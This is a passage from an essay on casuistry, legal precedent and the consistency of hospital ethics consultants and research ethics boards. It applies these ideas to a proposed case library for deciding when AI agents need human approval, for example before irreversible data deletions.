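Wildes (1993), in *The Priesthood of Bioethics and the Return of Casuistry*, argues that Jonsen and Toulmin misunderstood the tradition they were reviving. They took their model from Roman Catholic confession, where priest and penitent belonged to a community with shared moral values and a recognised authority, but a modern secular society has no such community. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* similarly argues that *phronesis*, the practical wisdom on which casuists rely, requires attention to the goods at stake as well as the details, and that people who disagree about those goods are unlikely to reach agreement by studying cases.

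Arras gives an example from American health policy. The political philosopher Michael Walzer looked at what the country had already chosen to pay for and concluded that it was committed to providing care according to need. Someone else could see the same programmes as grudging exceptions to a free market, and we can't tell from past choices alone which interpretation is right.

Arras concedes the point but denies that it defeats casuistry. Casuistry gets its direction from the people who use it, so there can be a Jewish casuistry, a Catholic one and even one belonging to a single intensive care unit. Abstract theories of justice are no better at producing agreement. Clinicians, courts and medical societies have reached a good deal of agreement about death and dying, largely by reasoning from cases, but not about abortion. He concludes that analogies can often narrow a disagreement even when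 they cannot end it.

Publishing reasons does not create shared values, so this objection mostly holds. But an institution can work without shared values. A court's decision binds people who think it wrong, because they accept the court's authority. A library of oversight cases would need a body with comparable authority, or it would work only among organisations that already agreed on most of what mattered.

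### When two comparisons give two answers

Tomlinson, in *Casuistry in medical ethics* (1994), concludes that casuistry achieves much less than its advocates think and shares some weaknesses of the principle-based methods it was meant to replace. One such weakness is indeterminacy, because a new case may resemble several old ones that have different answers.

Arras gives the example of anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain and soon die, and asks whether surgeons may use their hearts to save other babies. Supporters compare these infants to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compare them to fetuses that cannot survive, and the national commission had rejected any research that would shorten the lives of such fetuses. Both comparisons are reasonable. Choosing between them requires a view about what death is and what respect for a dying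 infant demands, and the cases do not provide one.

A casuist who compares each new case with only one paradigm has no good answer to this, because the choice of paradigm largely decides the outcome. Some defenders of casuistry compare the case with at least two paradigms that support different judgements, and argue about which it resembles more closely in the ways that matter. Robert's doctors did this when they placed him between the ordinary parents and the trisomy baby. Two careful people can still reach different conclusions, but each has to explain why one resemblance counts for more.

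Stating the reasons behind a precedent makes it clear when the precedent would stop applying. The University of Washington works through the case of John, a lawyer with Huntington's disease who took an overdose and pinned a note to his shirt refusing treatment. The precedent in this case supports treating him because doctors doubt his capacity to decide, they can easily treat the overdose, and he may die if they do not. If the team already knew that he refused all treatment, and the treatment was much less likely to work, they would have to look for a different precedent.

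In a published library, indeterminacy is mainly a problem for the first case of its kind. Once someone has chosen between two analogies and explained why, later reviewers can follow that reasoning or dispute it. However, an early choice may become the standard merely because it came first.

### Old prejudices and questions nobody asks

If casuists only refine the judgements people already make, they will also refine people's prejudices. In 1963 the physician Chester Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, debilitated residents of a Jewish nursing home to test a theory about immunity. Southam had federal funding and strong support from the medical profession, and leading journalists mocked his critics. If eminent researchers had compiled a case library that year, they might well have recorded the experiment as acceptable. New York's Board of Regents, which was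 not a panel of researchers, held him to account for unprofessional conduct.

Arras admits that a backward-looking method may have conservative tendencies, but offers two replies. First, a society's traditions usually contain the means to criticise its practices, as Martin Luther King Jr. showed when he appealed to white racists as a fellow Christian. Second, people who reason from principles have been just as blind. Philosophers, for example, knew about equal respect for centuries without applying it to women. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* identifies a more manageable form of the problem, in which values change between the precedent and the present case. A published library can deal with this by dating its cases and withdrawing those that no longer hold, much as NSPE flags its oldest opinions.

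Arras also fears that a society that always reasons from the nearest precedent will end up accommodating every new technology, whatever its long-term cost, and this objection is harder to answer. For example, public insurance already pays for dialysis, kidney transplants, long-term ventilation and open-heart surgery. Some of these may cost even more than heart transplants, so by analogy it should pay for those too, provided that they work. The comparison is fair, but people who reason this way never have to ask how much of the health budget should go to expensive life-saving treatment, or which patients will lose out.

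Publication and stated reasons would not help with this, because the reasons in a case library are about individual cases. Reviewers might decide a thousand times, correctly each time, that an AI agent could act without approval. They would never have to consider whether the company should depend on agents for all thousand tasks, or whether it still employed anyone who could take those tasks back.

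## When does a past decision bind a later one?

A casuist can learn from an old case without having to follow it, but common-law courts often have less choice. Under the doctrine of precedent, or *stare decisis*, a judge treats a past decision as a reason to decide a similar case the same way, even if the judge would have decided the first one differently. A case library for AI oversight would need some rule of this kind so that reviewers could tell how much weight to give a recorded decision.

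### Following, distinguishing and overruling

In a precedent, lawyers look for the facts, the outcome and the reason for the outcome, called the *ratio decidendi*. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which supports the passenger's complaint of discrimination, but it is also a safety or hygiene risk. The court rules for the airline because of the risk.

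Another passenger then complains that the airline refused a dog, which was also restrained and also a risk. The judge has up to three options:

- *follow* the precedent and find for the airline for the same reason;
- *distinguish* it by pointing to a difference that matters, such as the dog being the passenger's assistance animal;
- *overrule* it by declaring that the crocodile decision was wrong and no longer binds anyone.

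Distinguishing the crocodile decision leaves it in force for ordinary pets, while overruling removes it altogether. Any court may distinguish an earlier decision, but a lower court cannot overrule the courts above it. *Foolish Consistency* (Peters, 1996) notes that even the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, recognised its power to overrule its own decisions only in 1966.

The reason for a decision determines which later cases it binds. If the court had found for the airline because the animal was both a risk and a reptile, the decision would not have affected the dog. According to Mullins, English courts rarely state the ratio (the reason for the decision) expressly, so later judges often have to construct it. The designers of a case library could spare reviewers much of that work by giving the reason its own field in every record.

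### How much force should a precedent have?

A *binding* precedent is one that a later judge must follow or distinguish, unless the judge has the power to overrule it. A *persuasive* precedent, such as a foreign court's ruling, is one that the judge should consider but may decide that other reasons outweigh. Re's *Precedent as Permission* describes a third possibility, in which following precedent is always lawful but never compulsory.

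Re thinks a precedent can change what judges do even if nobody has to follow it. It gives them a shortcut to a reasonably good answer. It also protects them from pressure, because a judge can tell political allies "I am following precedent" without arguing about who is right. In 2020 the US Chief Justice applied an abortion precedent he had dissented from. Re suggests that the precedent may have allowed him to moderate the Court at a tense time more than it constrained him. On this view, treating precedent as permission suits the Supreme Court because nobody can force it to follow its own decisions.

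The shield would be useful in AI oversight too. A reviewer whose manager wants an agent to work faster could point to a precedent that required approval. But if all precedents were permissive, two reviewers could give opposite answers on identical facts without either breaking a rule, and a company designing an agent could not rely on past decisions. Re also describes a mixed arrangement in which courts must generally follow precedent, but may choose whether to follow it when they have sufficient grounds to depart from it. That would give companies more certainty while keeping the shield.

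### Can casuists change their minds?

The philosopher Norbert Paulo responds to the charge that casuistry preserves old prejudices. He argues that casuists can distinguish and overrule past cases just as courts do, so their method need not be conservative.

In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo divides the resolution of a case into a description, a question, the reasoning, a ruling that answers the question, and a result for the people involved. People deciding later cases draw on the ruling, which is a tentative rule, rather than the result. If a new case has the same features, a casuist can usually just apply the rule. Analogies matter most when a group has decided few cases, and become less necessary as rules accumulate.

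Paulo borrows two conditions from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for new cases that the rule does not seem to fit. A person who distinguishes a precedent may only add a condition to its rule, and the narrower rule must still justify the original decision. The hospital team that treated Robert Johnson could have described its reasoning as narrowing "parents decide" to "parents decide unless the treatment is futile and very hard on the child", which still gives the right answer for ordinary parents.

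Distinguishing cannot correct a precedent that was wrong from the start. If a library had recorded Southam's cancer-cell injections as acceptable, any narrower version of the rule would still have to justify injecting those 22 patients. The precedent would have to be overruled, which a court has the authority to do, but a loose community of ethicists can only stop citing the case. Hessler's review of Paulo's 2016 book, *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics*, credits him with pointing out that casuistry has no authoritative source of norms. Paulo's comparison therefore shows that casuistry can change if some institution has the power to change it.

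Hessler also expects committed casuists to object to Paulo's account because it makes their method depend on rules. Their objection matters less for an oversight standard because its users want to know the rule before they act.

### Ranking reasons

The philosopher John Horty has proposed a "reason model" for calculating what a precedent requires. A court that decides a case ranks the reasons on each side, and later courts must not contradict that ranking. Horty has shown that this constraint permits the same decisions as letting later courts narrow earlier rules under Raz's two conditions.

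Suppose an AI agent proposed to delete some customer records permanently. The factor in favour of requiring a person's approval was that the deletion was irreversible, meaning nobody could undo it within the system. The factor against was that the agent was well tested. The reviewers required approval because the deletion was irreversible, and so ranked "irreversible" above "well tested".

Mullins gives the general definitions. A case has a set of factors X, an outcome s and a reason R, which consists of one or more factors in X that favour s. The decision produces this ranking:

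U < V if U is a set of factors in X favouring the losing side and V is a set of factors favouring s that includes all of R.

A library is inconsistent if, for some pair of reasons U and V, its cases produce both U < V and V < U. Reviewers may decide a new case for a given reason if adding that decision leaves the library consistent. If they have no permitted reason for one outcome, they must choose the other.

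In the deletion precedent, X is {irreversible, well tested} and R is {irreversible}, so {well tested} < {irreversible}. Now suppose another well-tested agent proposes an irreversible deletion, with no other factors present. A reviewer who wanted to let it proceed without approval could only cite "well tested". That would produce {irreversible} < {well tested}, which contradicts the precedent, so the reviewer must require approval. The same is true if the records also belong to a partner company, because that factor also favours requiring approval.

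The answer can change if staff could re-enter most of the data from a backup on a separate server. The backup is a factor against requiring approval, and it was absent from the precedent. The reviewer may now let the agent proceed *because of the backup*, which adds {irreversible} < {backup} to the ranking and contradicts nothing already in it. The reviewer may also require approval, as in the precedent, which would rank the backup below irreversibility. The model allows either decision and leaves the choice to the reviewer's judgement.

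The reviewer may not let the agent proceed on the ground that it is well tested. That reason would reverse the precedent's ranking and make the library inconsistent, even though the outcome would be the same as in the permitted decision.

The wording of the reason also affects later cases. If the reviewer cites only the backup, a barely tested agent with a backup can also proceed, unless a new factor favours requiring approval. The decision does not extend to that agent if the reviewer cites both the backup and the testing. A cautious reviewer can therefore limit a decision's effect on later cases by citing more factors.

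### When the library already contradicts itself

With hundreds of cases and many reviewers, somebody will eventually give the wrong reason and make the library inconsistent. Horty's basic definition would then permit no decision at all, because no new decision can make an inconsistent library consistent. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) examines a solution that Horty had suggested, which is to require that a new decision not add any *new* inconsistency.

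A decision-maker checks each possible decision against two kinds of earlier case. An earlier case *defeats* the decision if it had the opposite outcome, the reason for that outcome is present in the new case, and the reason now proposed was also present in the earlier case. An earlier case *supports* the decision if it had the same outcome, the reason now proposed includes the earlier reason, and the earlier case contained every opposing factor in the new case. A decision is forbidden if at least one case defeats it and none supports it.

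Suppose that the library contains the original deletion precedent and the mistaken decision:

- Case 1 was irreversible and the agent was well tested. The reviewers required approval because the deletion was irreversible.
- Case 2 was irreversible, the agent was well tested and there was a backup. The reviewers did not require approval, and the reason they gave was that the agent was well tested.

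Canavotto's rule gives the following results for new irreversible deletions by well-tested agents:

| Additional factors | Permitted decision |
|---|---|
| None | Either |
| Backup | No approval needed |
| Records belong to a partner | Approval needed |
| Both | Either, but the reason must include the backup if the agent may proceed, or the partner's records if it may not |

In the third row, Case 1 defeats a decision to let the agent proceed, and Case 2 cannot support that decision because it involved no partner. Two contradictory precedents can therefore still produce a clear duty. Canavotto proves that reviewers always have at least one permitted decision and never face contradictory duties. The number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of cases, so software could check a decision against even a large library.

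The first row, however, shows the damage from one badly reasoned decision. The decision reopened the question of how to handle an irreversible deletion by a well-tested agent, which Case 1 had settled.

When either outcome would contradict some precedent but the rule allows both, Canavotto suggests preferring one decision over the other if fewer cases defeat it and at least as many support it. Here the two decisions tie, with one case on each side. In a larger library, this method would often give an answer, but counting favours the kind of case people have recorded most often, regardless of how carefully each case was decided.

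Other researchers look at where each precedent came from. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, as its title indicates, considers time and jurisdiction, and *When Precedents Clash* (2024) uses the court hierarchy and the date. Preferring the later case would be a mistake in the deletion example, because the later case is badly reasoned. Preferring a senior panel's decision is safer if the panel takes more care. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray) treats each applicable precedent as uncertain evidence, learns from data how reliable it is, and calculates a decision with a confidence score. A low score could tell a reviewer to ask for help, but it would not give a customer whose records are at stake a reason for the decision that they could accept or dispute.

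All these methods let people keep working with a contradictory library. None of them removes the bad precedent, which someone still has to overrule.

### Can a reviewer always find a way around a precedent?

No two situations are identical, so a determined reviewer might distinguish any precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) shows that 26 factors allow 2<sup>26</sup> combinations, or about 67 million, so a new case will rarely match an old one exactly.

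Horty's model prevents some evasion because a reviewer can depart from a precedent only by citing a new factor that favours the opposite outcome. The day of the week on which the second deletion happened, for example, would not count. But such a factor can still be irrelevant to the question the precedent settled. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* therefore recommends comparing cases one issue at a time. In its example, each issue depends on at most five lower-level items and so has at most 32 combinations, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every combination. That is a realistic size for a library, although people would have to agree on the issues first.

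A later court can also get around a precedent by changing the reason for the earlier decision, which Mullins considers a greater threat. Suppose a court has ruled that an airline must carry a dog because it is an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not rely on that. A later court that wants to exclude an unleashed assistance dog can reread the precedent as requiring both an assistance animal and a leash, even though the new case contains no additional factor.

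Courts do read precedents narrowly, sometimes to good effect. English law once made workers, not their employer, liable for injuries to fellow workers. The House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading the old cases as applying only when both workers were engaged in the same activity. But Mullins proves that if courts reread every precedent as narrowly as possible, the reasons earlier courts gave have no formal effect. A precedent would then control only cases whose facts support the same outcome at least as strongly.

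Horty replies that such rereading is really overruling. Mullins largely agrees but calls it "constrained overruling", because the court must keep the original outcome and cannot invent facts. Distinguishing adds a comparison to the ranking of reasons and so gives later courts more guidance, while rereading removes some comparisons and overruling removes everything the case contributed. Mullins therefore sees good reason to limit rereading to courts that can also overrule. A case library could adopt the same rule by letting any reviewer distinguish a case but allowing only a designated panel to change its recorded reason.

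Repeated use also protects a precedent. If a second court relies on the same reason in a case about an assistance dog that was off its leash, the narrower reading no longer fits both cases. Mullins does not think this strictly forbids a later court from reinterpreting only the first case, but a court that did so would look opportunistic.

### Does following precedent multiply mistakes?

The better a library prevents evasion, the more harm a bad precedent can do. Peters writes that when courts follow one wrong decision, it becomes two, then three, and soon a "line" of cases. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia warns that "many an error by the same example" will follow a bad precedent. Thomas Hobbes thought that no judge's error should bind that judge or anyone else.

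Peters discusses *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, in which the US Supreme Court in 1992 upheld the core of *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion decision. The main opinion relied heavily on precedent and argued that the Court should stand by *Roe* even if it had been wrong. People who thought *Roe* unjust saw this as repeating an injustice for the sake of consistency. When the Court overruled both decisions in 2022, people who thought *Roe* right complained that precedent had given it too little protection.

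Peters acknowledges that precedent reproduces good decisions as well as bad ones, that courts can overrule clear errors, and that lawyers are ingenious at distinguishing new cases from old ones. But he argues that consistency is valuable only for its consequences, not in itself, and that no court should decide a case unjustly to match an earlier one.

In AI oversight, following precedent makes decisions more predictable and helps ensure equal treatment. Those benefits are a good reason to follow a precedent that is slightly worse than the best answer, but not to let an agent cause serious damage because an earlier panel misjudged the risk. However, if every reviewer may disregard any precedent that seems wrong, precedents no longer bind, and reviewers will disagree about which ones are wrong.

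One solution is to require reviewers to follow precedents but leave overruling them to the panel. A reviewer who thinks a precedent wrongly lets agents act without approval could pause the action and refer the question to the panel. A reviewer who thinks a precedent wrongly *requires* approval could follow it until the panel answers, which would usually just cause some delay. This limits the damage only if the panel answers quickly and somebody reports how past decisions turned out. Those reports are needed because an agent's mistaken deletion may go unnoticed for months, whereas a court hears from the losing side.

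### Are factors just categories under another name?

To use Horty's model, someone has to name the factors, decide which side each one favours and judge whether each is present, which is already a kind of classification. In the deletion example, a reviewer who thought a backup made the deletion reversible would have left "irreversible" out of the facts, and the precedent would not have applied.

Canavotto and Horty (2023) partly answer this by applying the reason model to intermediate factors as well as final outcomes. Precedent could then settle whether a deletion counts as irreversible. Reviewers might decide that it does, even though a backup exists, if nobody has ever tried to restore data from that backup. Later reviewers would have to follow or distinguish that decision, and the meaning of "irreversible" would develop case by case. The process still has to start from basic facts that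 somebody recognised as relevant and wrote down.

Missing facts also cause problems. Mullins warns against assuming a factor is absent because nobody mentioned it, and against treating every absence as a point for the other side. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but the absence of a bribe does not count in its favor. If an oversight record does not mention a backup, there may have been none, or nobody may have asked. A form with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown" would help distinguish these cases.

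Simple factors also can't express degrees. "Well tested" might mean ten trial runs or ten thousand, and a decision about 500 records may be a poor guide to one about 10,000. Researchers have extended the model to ordered values, but someone still has to choose the scales.

The objection is therefore right that a case library needs shared categories, but a list of factors settles less in advance than a taxonomy does. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme never lets an agent take an irreversible action alone, however well tested it is. A factor list need only include irreversibility as a reason to require approval, and testing and backups as reasons not to. Reviewers decide which factors matter more when a real case requires it, with the details in front of them.

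## How consistently do hospital ethics consultants judge the same case?

Hospitals have for decades used clinical ethics consultants to advise staff, patients and families on ethically disputed decisions about care, such as whether to turn off a ventilator. Consultants weigh competing reasons one case at a time. They have professional guidelines but no binding precedent, so studies of their work give some idea of how much people agree when no past decision binds them.

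### From request to written recommendation

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) publishes the main US standard for this work. Under the 2024 review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, anyone involved in a patient's care may ask for a consultation, and the doctor in charge cannot veto the request. A consultant should respond within one business day, or on the same day if the matter is urgent. The work then goes roughly as follows:

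- The consultants clarify the ethical question with the person who asked for help.
- They read the medical record, talk to the staff and normally meet the patient or whoever decides for the patient.
- They look up relevant hospital policies, professional guidelines, published literature and precedent cases.
- They work out which options are ethically acceptable and help the people involved to agree on one.
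- They write a note in the patient's record with the question, the facts, the options, the reasoning and any recommendations.

A recommendation may concern only the next step, such as trying to reach the patient's daughter, and some consultations end without a recommendation. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) analysed 243 consultations at a German university hospital, where the service starts with a meeting to help the parties reach their own solution. Of the 236 consultations with a recorded outcome, 131 led to a recommendation, always because someone had asked for one. Formal consultations led to a recommendation in 90% of cases, and meetings with relatives in 17%. A meeting that ends in agreement may be what the family needed, but it leaves later consultants little to follow.

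Most people who do ethics consultations in hospitals are not ethicists. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals in 2017 and 2018, and 77% took part. Among hospitals with an active consultation service, 65% usually assign a case to a small team, 19% to an individual and 16% to a full committee. Physicians and nurses make up almost half of the consultants, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators. Only 8% of consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% had learned the work independently, without formal supervision.

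Services also differ in how they gather facts. About 70% of services often or always spoke one-to-one with patients or relatives, and 63% often or always observed the patient directly. A consultant who has met the family and one who has read only the chart may disagree because they know different things. Researchers can remove that difference by giving every consultant the same written case.

### One patient, seven versions

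Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking surveyed 154 attendees at the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1993. The response rate was 77%. Of those who replied, 81% sat on ethics committees and 62% were ethics consultants. Each read seven descriptions of a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who may be awake but shows no awareness. The descriptions varied in what the family wanted and in the patient's advance directive (written instructions for future care). For each one, respondents had to recommend what to do about life-prolonging treatment.

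The consultants broadly agreed on one of the seven versions of the case. When the directive and the family both favoured stopping treatment, 93% recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations for the other six versions varied considerably. The patient's wishes influenced the advice, but no respondent followed the directive every time. Family wishes, legal constraints and the use of scarce resources also played a part.

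Respondents probably agreed partly because the directive and the family supported the same answer, so no one had to choose between them. When the two conflict, a consultant has to rank them, and the next consultant is free to rank them differently. Horty's reason model addresses this gap by requiring later decisions to follow the rankings set by earlier ones.

The survey also found that respondents' advice depended on whether they would want life-prolonging treatment for themselves in that condition. This influence is harder to excuse, because a consultant's own preference should not affect advice about a patient who has left instructions. However, Fox and Stocking could not say which respondents had given bad advice, because most of the guidelines they checked were too equivocal to judge it by.

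The survey probably overstates the disagreement patients would meet in a hospital. Respondents answered individually, whereas most hospitals use a team, and colleagues may talk someone out of an eccentric view. More than a third of the respondents were not consultants. The survey is also over thirty years old. *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (Fox, Daskal and Stocking, 2007) is a follow-up study of the same kind of patient, but the newest measurements of agreement come from physicians.

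### Agreement depends on the cases

Two recent studies found very different levels of agreement among physicians. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 physicians to choose between two recommendations in each of 50 dilemmas. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was only 0.244, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of the votes. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and found a kappa of 0.77.

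The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. Chandak and colleagues wanted dilemmas in which each option would sacrifice something important. In one, doctors must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which would protect the patient but override their wishes. Physician reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidate cases, leaving 50 that were deliberately hard.

Mugu and colleagues adapted their cases from published ones and from clinical experience, and at least some had a textbook answer. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently, so the surgeon cannot operate until a parent or guardian consents.

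Neither study tested ethics consultants, but the contrast suggests that the choice of cases could distort a test of an AI oversight standard. Reviewers would look very consistent if the test contained only routine password resets, and very inconsistent if it contained only disputed deletions on other companies' systems. A fair test would need roughly the mix of cases that reviewers see at work.

People can also disagree about which principles are at stake before they weigh them. Chandak and colleagues had eight physicians label whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Pairs of physicians chose the same label 59% of the time. In 83% of their disagreements, one physician thought the option affected the principle and the other thought it did not. A case library that relied on ranked factors would face the same difficulty, because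 a precedent about autonomy cannot guide a reviewer who does not think autonomy is at stake.

Both studies also show that consistent answers are not necessarily right. Mugu and colleagues gave their cases to three AI language models, which agreed with one another almost as well as the physicians did (kappa 0.73). Yet each model's agreement with the physicians' majority answer was between 0 and 0.32 until the researchers reworked the instructions. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024) reports that, on difficult ethics questions, models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time and physicians only 55.9%. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model, used unchecked, would spread its own values to patients at scale. A shared case library could likewise spread the values of whoever decided its first cases.

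### Which sources do consultants use?

ASBH expects consultants' advice to fit the relevant literature, professional statements and policies. That should produce some consistency if consultants all use the same documents. *On What Grounds?* (Turner, Brummett and Salter, 2025) surveyed 95 ethics consultants and educators about which references they used for consultation and teaching. The respondents named 451 references. According to Kusterbeck, a journalist who interviewed Turner, 315 of these were named by only one respondent.

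The respondents were volunteers from two professional email lists. Many of the differences in their answers may be harmless. Turner told Kusterbeck that people cited different textbooks for the same point about who should decide for a patient, and two consultants can reach the same recommendation from different books. Turner and colleagues leave the question of how much of the variation reflects real disagreement to future research.

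Two of the references that respondents cited most often are statements by respected professional societies on potentially inappropriate treatment, which includes treatment that a family demands and doctors think they should not give. The statements define such treatment differently, so one consultant can cite one statement to support withdrawing life-sustaining treatment while a colleague cites the other to oppose it.

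Having consultants read more of the same sources would not solve this problem, because the two statements are already widely shared. A case library that contained both, with no rule about which prevails, would preserve the disagreement but make it easier to find. Only 53% of respondents said they cited references in their consultation notes, so a doctor who reads two conflicting recommendations often cannot trace the difference to its source.

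### Can raters agree on good work?

ASBH has mostly tried to standardise how consultants work, leaving room for different answers. It promotes the third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation* as a way to support consistent decisions through a common vocabulary and framework. A common approach may not be enough to make decisions consistent. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) gave one case about a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan. All four aimed for consensus and appeared to use much the same method, but the American and Japanese experts differed in their assessments and recommendations. A study with four participants cannot show how common such differences are.

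The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, developed a way to grade ethics consultations from their written records. *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, by Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, describes the method. Raters examine four elements of each record: the ethics question, the information about the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations. They then give the whole record one score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). Scores of 3 and 4 count as acceptable.

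Raters found it hard to agree even on this. In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magnus reports that raters agreed 43% of the time on the four-point scale and 74% on pass or fail. Some of that increase comes from having fewer options. If raters used every score equally often, they would agree by chance 25% of the time with four scores and 50% with two. Correcting for this, kappa would rise from 0.24 to 0.48, so the simpler scale would still be better, but by less than the percentages suggest.

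The VA team next put 28 ethics consultants through a six-session online training course (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018, *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*). In each session, participants rated one or two real records and discussed them with the teachers, and the researchers compared their scores with those experts had already set. Accuracy improved with practice, but only a minority reached the target of matching the experts at least 80% of the time. Participants were better at separating acceptable records from unacceptable ones than at giving the exact score, and they did best with records that were clearly strong or clearly poor.

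Of these studies, this course comes closest to testing worked cases. Participants learned a standard by judging examples with agreed answers, which is how casuists use paradigm cases, and their judgements moved towards those answers. They had few examples, perhaps a dozen at most, so a larger collection might have helped more. Some of the gain may have come from the discussion or from growing used to the tool.

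The scores measure the quality of the written reasoning, so two consultants who gave opposite advice could both earn a 4. The scores can also fail to reflect good work. Nadolny, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Assessment of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, tried the tool on 21 German records, which took about 11 minutes each. They point out that it does not cover how consultants talk to people, which may be the core of the job, and that the result depends heavily on how much detail a hospital puts in its records. Raters who expect different amounts of detail may also give the same record different scores.

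Few hospitals formally evaluate their ethics consultations. Fox and colleagues found that the share that do fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 19.1% in their later survey. About a quarter of the hospitals that described their process relied entirely on consultants reviewing their own service's past cases. A hospital that never compares its consultants' advice can't tell how consistently they judge cases.

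### When is disagreement reasonable?

Turner considers some of this variation acceptable. In the interview with Kusterbeck, Turner accepts that some questions have a settled answer. For example, parents may not refuse treatment that a sick child needs immediately to survive, and a patient who is able to decide may refuse life-sustaining treatment that is too burdensome. On other questions, Turner says, ethicists can reasonably differ because they have different values, assumptions or methods. Turner's example is a disputed technique that restores blood flow to a donor's organs after the heart has stopped and doctors have declared death. Turner thinks conflicting advice is not necessarily an ethical problem as long as consultants are open about why they disagree.

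The philosopher Matthew Shea thinks much more is settled. In *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics* (2024), he lists ten norms that most secular bioethicists accept, and argues that such norms almost always answer the question before a consultant is involved. One is that a person deciding for a patient must follow the patient's known wishes. By that norm, some of the disagreement in the 1993 survey was unreasonable, at least where the directive clearly covered the patient's situation.

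Shea criticises this consensus. It describes what the profession accepts, and people from many moral and religious traditions reject parts of it. A consultant who applies it faithfully will be consistent, but may not give the patient's family the moral guidance they wanted. In *Who am I to Say?*, Frush and Curlin (2026) similarly complain that reliability, reproducibility and patient autonomy have displaced practical judgement. They want ethics consultants to learn to give directive advice. That might help a family who feel abandoned with a list of options, but the advice they received would depend more on which consultant was on duty.

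Hospitals can tolerate much disagreement between consultants because a consultant usually only advises. Fox and colleagues report that, on average, services recommended a single best course in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable actions in 50%. The patient, the family or the doctor then chooses. Two consultants who favour different options may still describe the same range, so a survey that recorded only their favourites would understate their consistency.

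Even so, inconsistency can discourage staff from requesting consultations. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests among physicians, advance practice providers*, a 2021 survey of staff at an academic medical centre, some respondents said they would not request another consultation. Their reasons included a lack of specific advice and the variable quality of consultants and recommendations.

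Reasonable disagreement is harder to defend in AI oversight than in hospital ethics. A reviewer who must decide whether an agent may delete a partner company's records without approval cannot offer a range of acceptable answers, because the agent either waits for a person or does not. The partner cannot choose between two reviewers' opinions. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about the first such case, but after that somebody has to settle the question for everyone.

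### Would a shared library have helped?

None of these surveys gave people a shared, indexed library of decided cases and asked them to follow it. The results, especially the finding that consultants' advice varied with what they would want for themselves, therefore count against judging cases without such a library. They do not show that people would disagree as much if they had to follow a precedent or explain why it didn't apply.

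A typical hospital handles too few ethics cases for its own experience to replace a shared library. Fox and colleagues found that the median service handled three case consultations a year. ASBH's draft lists 24 typical kinds of concern, so a service at the median would need eight years to see each kind once, even if they came up equally often. Services also kept fewer detailed notes than a library would require. On average, their internal files included a detailed description or analysis for 65% of consultations.

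Storing records centrally would provide enough cases, and Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* reports that the VA's central database held more than 18,000 consultations. But a large archive makes advice more consistent only if consultants can find the relevant cases and have a reason to follow them. A direct test would give two groups of consultants the same new cases, let only one group search a library of decided cases, and compare the agreement within each group. The library should include some precedents that experts consider wrong, to test whether it makes consultants agree on bad advice.

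## What happened when research ethics boards tried to record their decisions as precedents?

Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, judge one case at a time and often disagree, as hospital ethics consultants do. Unlike most consultants, they can block a project. A few have tried to build case libraries so that later reviewers can follow earlier decisions. A researcher who wants to study people must send the board a protocol describing the study's aims, methods, data handling and ethical problems. As *Ethical considerations for researchers developing and testing minimal-risk devices* explains, the board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it. A reviewer who decides in advance whether an AI agent may act has much the same job.

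### One study, many boards

England has 67 research ethics committees under a national body, the Health Research Authority. A few times a year, the Authority sends the same real application to a group of committees and compares the minutes of their meetings. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (2017) and added a third, in which a research team took its trial to 12 committees without telling them that it was comparing their answers. A "provisional" opinion means that the committee wants changes or more information before giving a final opinion.

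| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average share of a committee's points that at least half the committees raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 35% |
| Blood transfusion in premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable, after the researchers replied | 32% |

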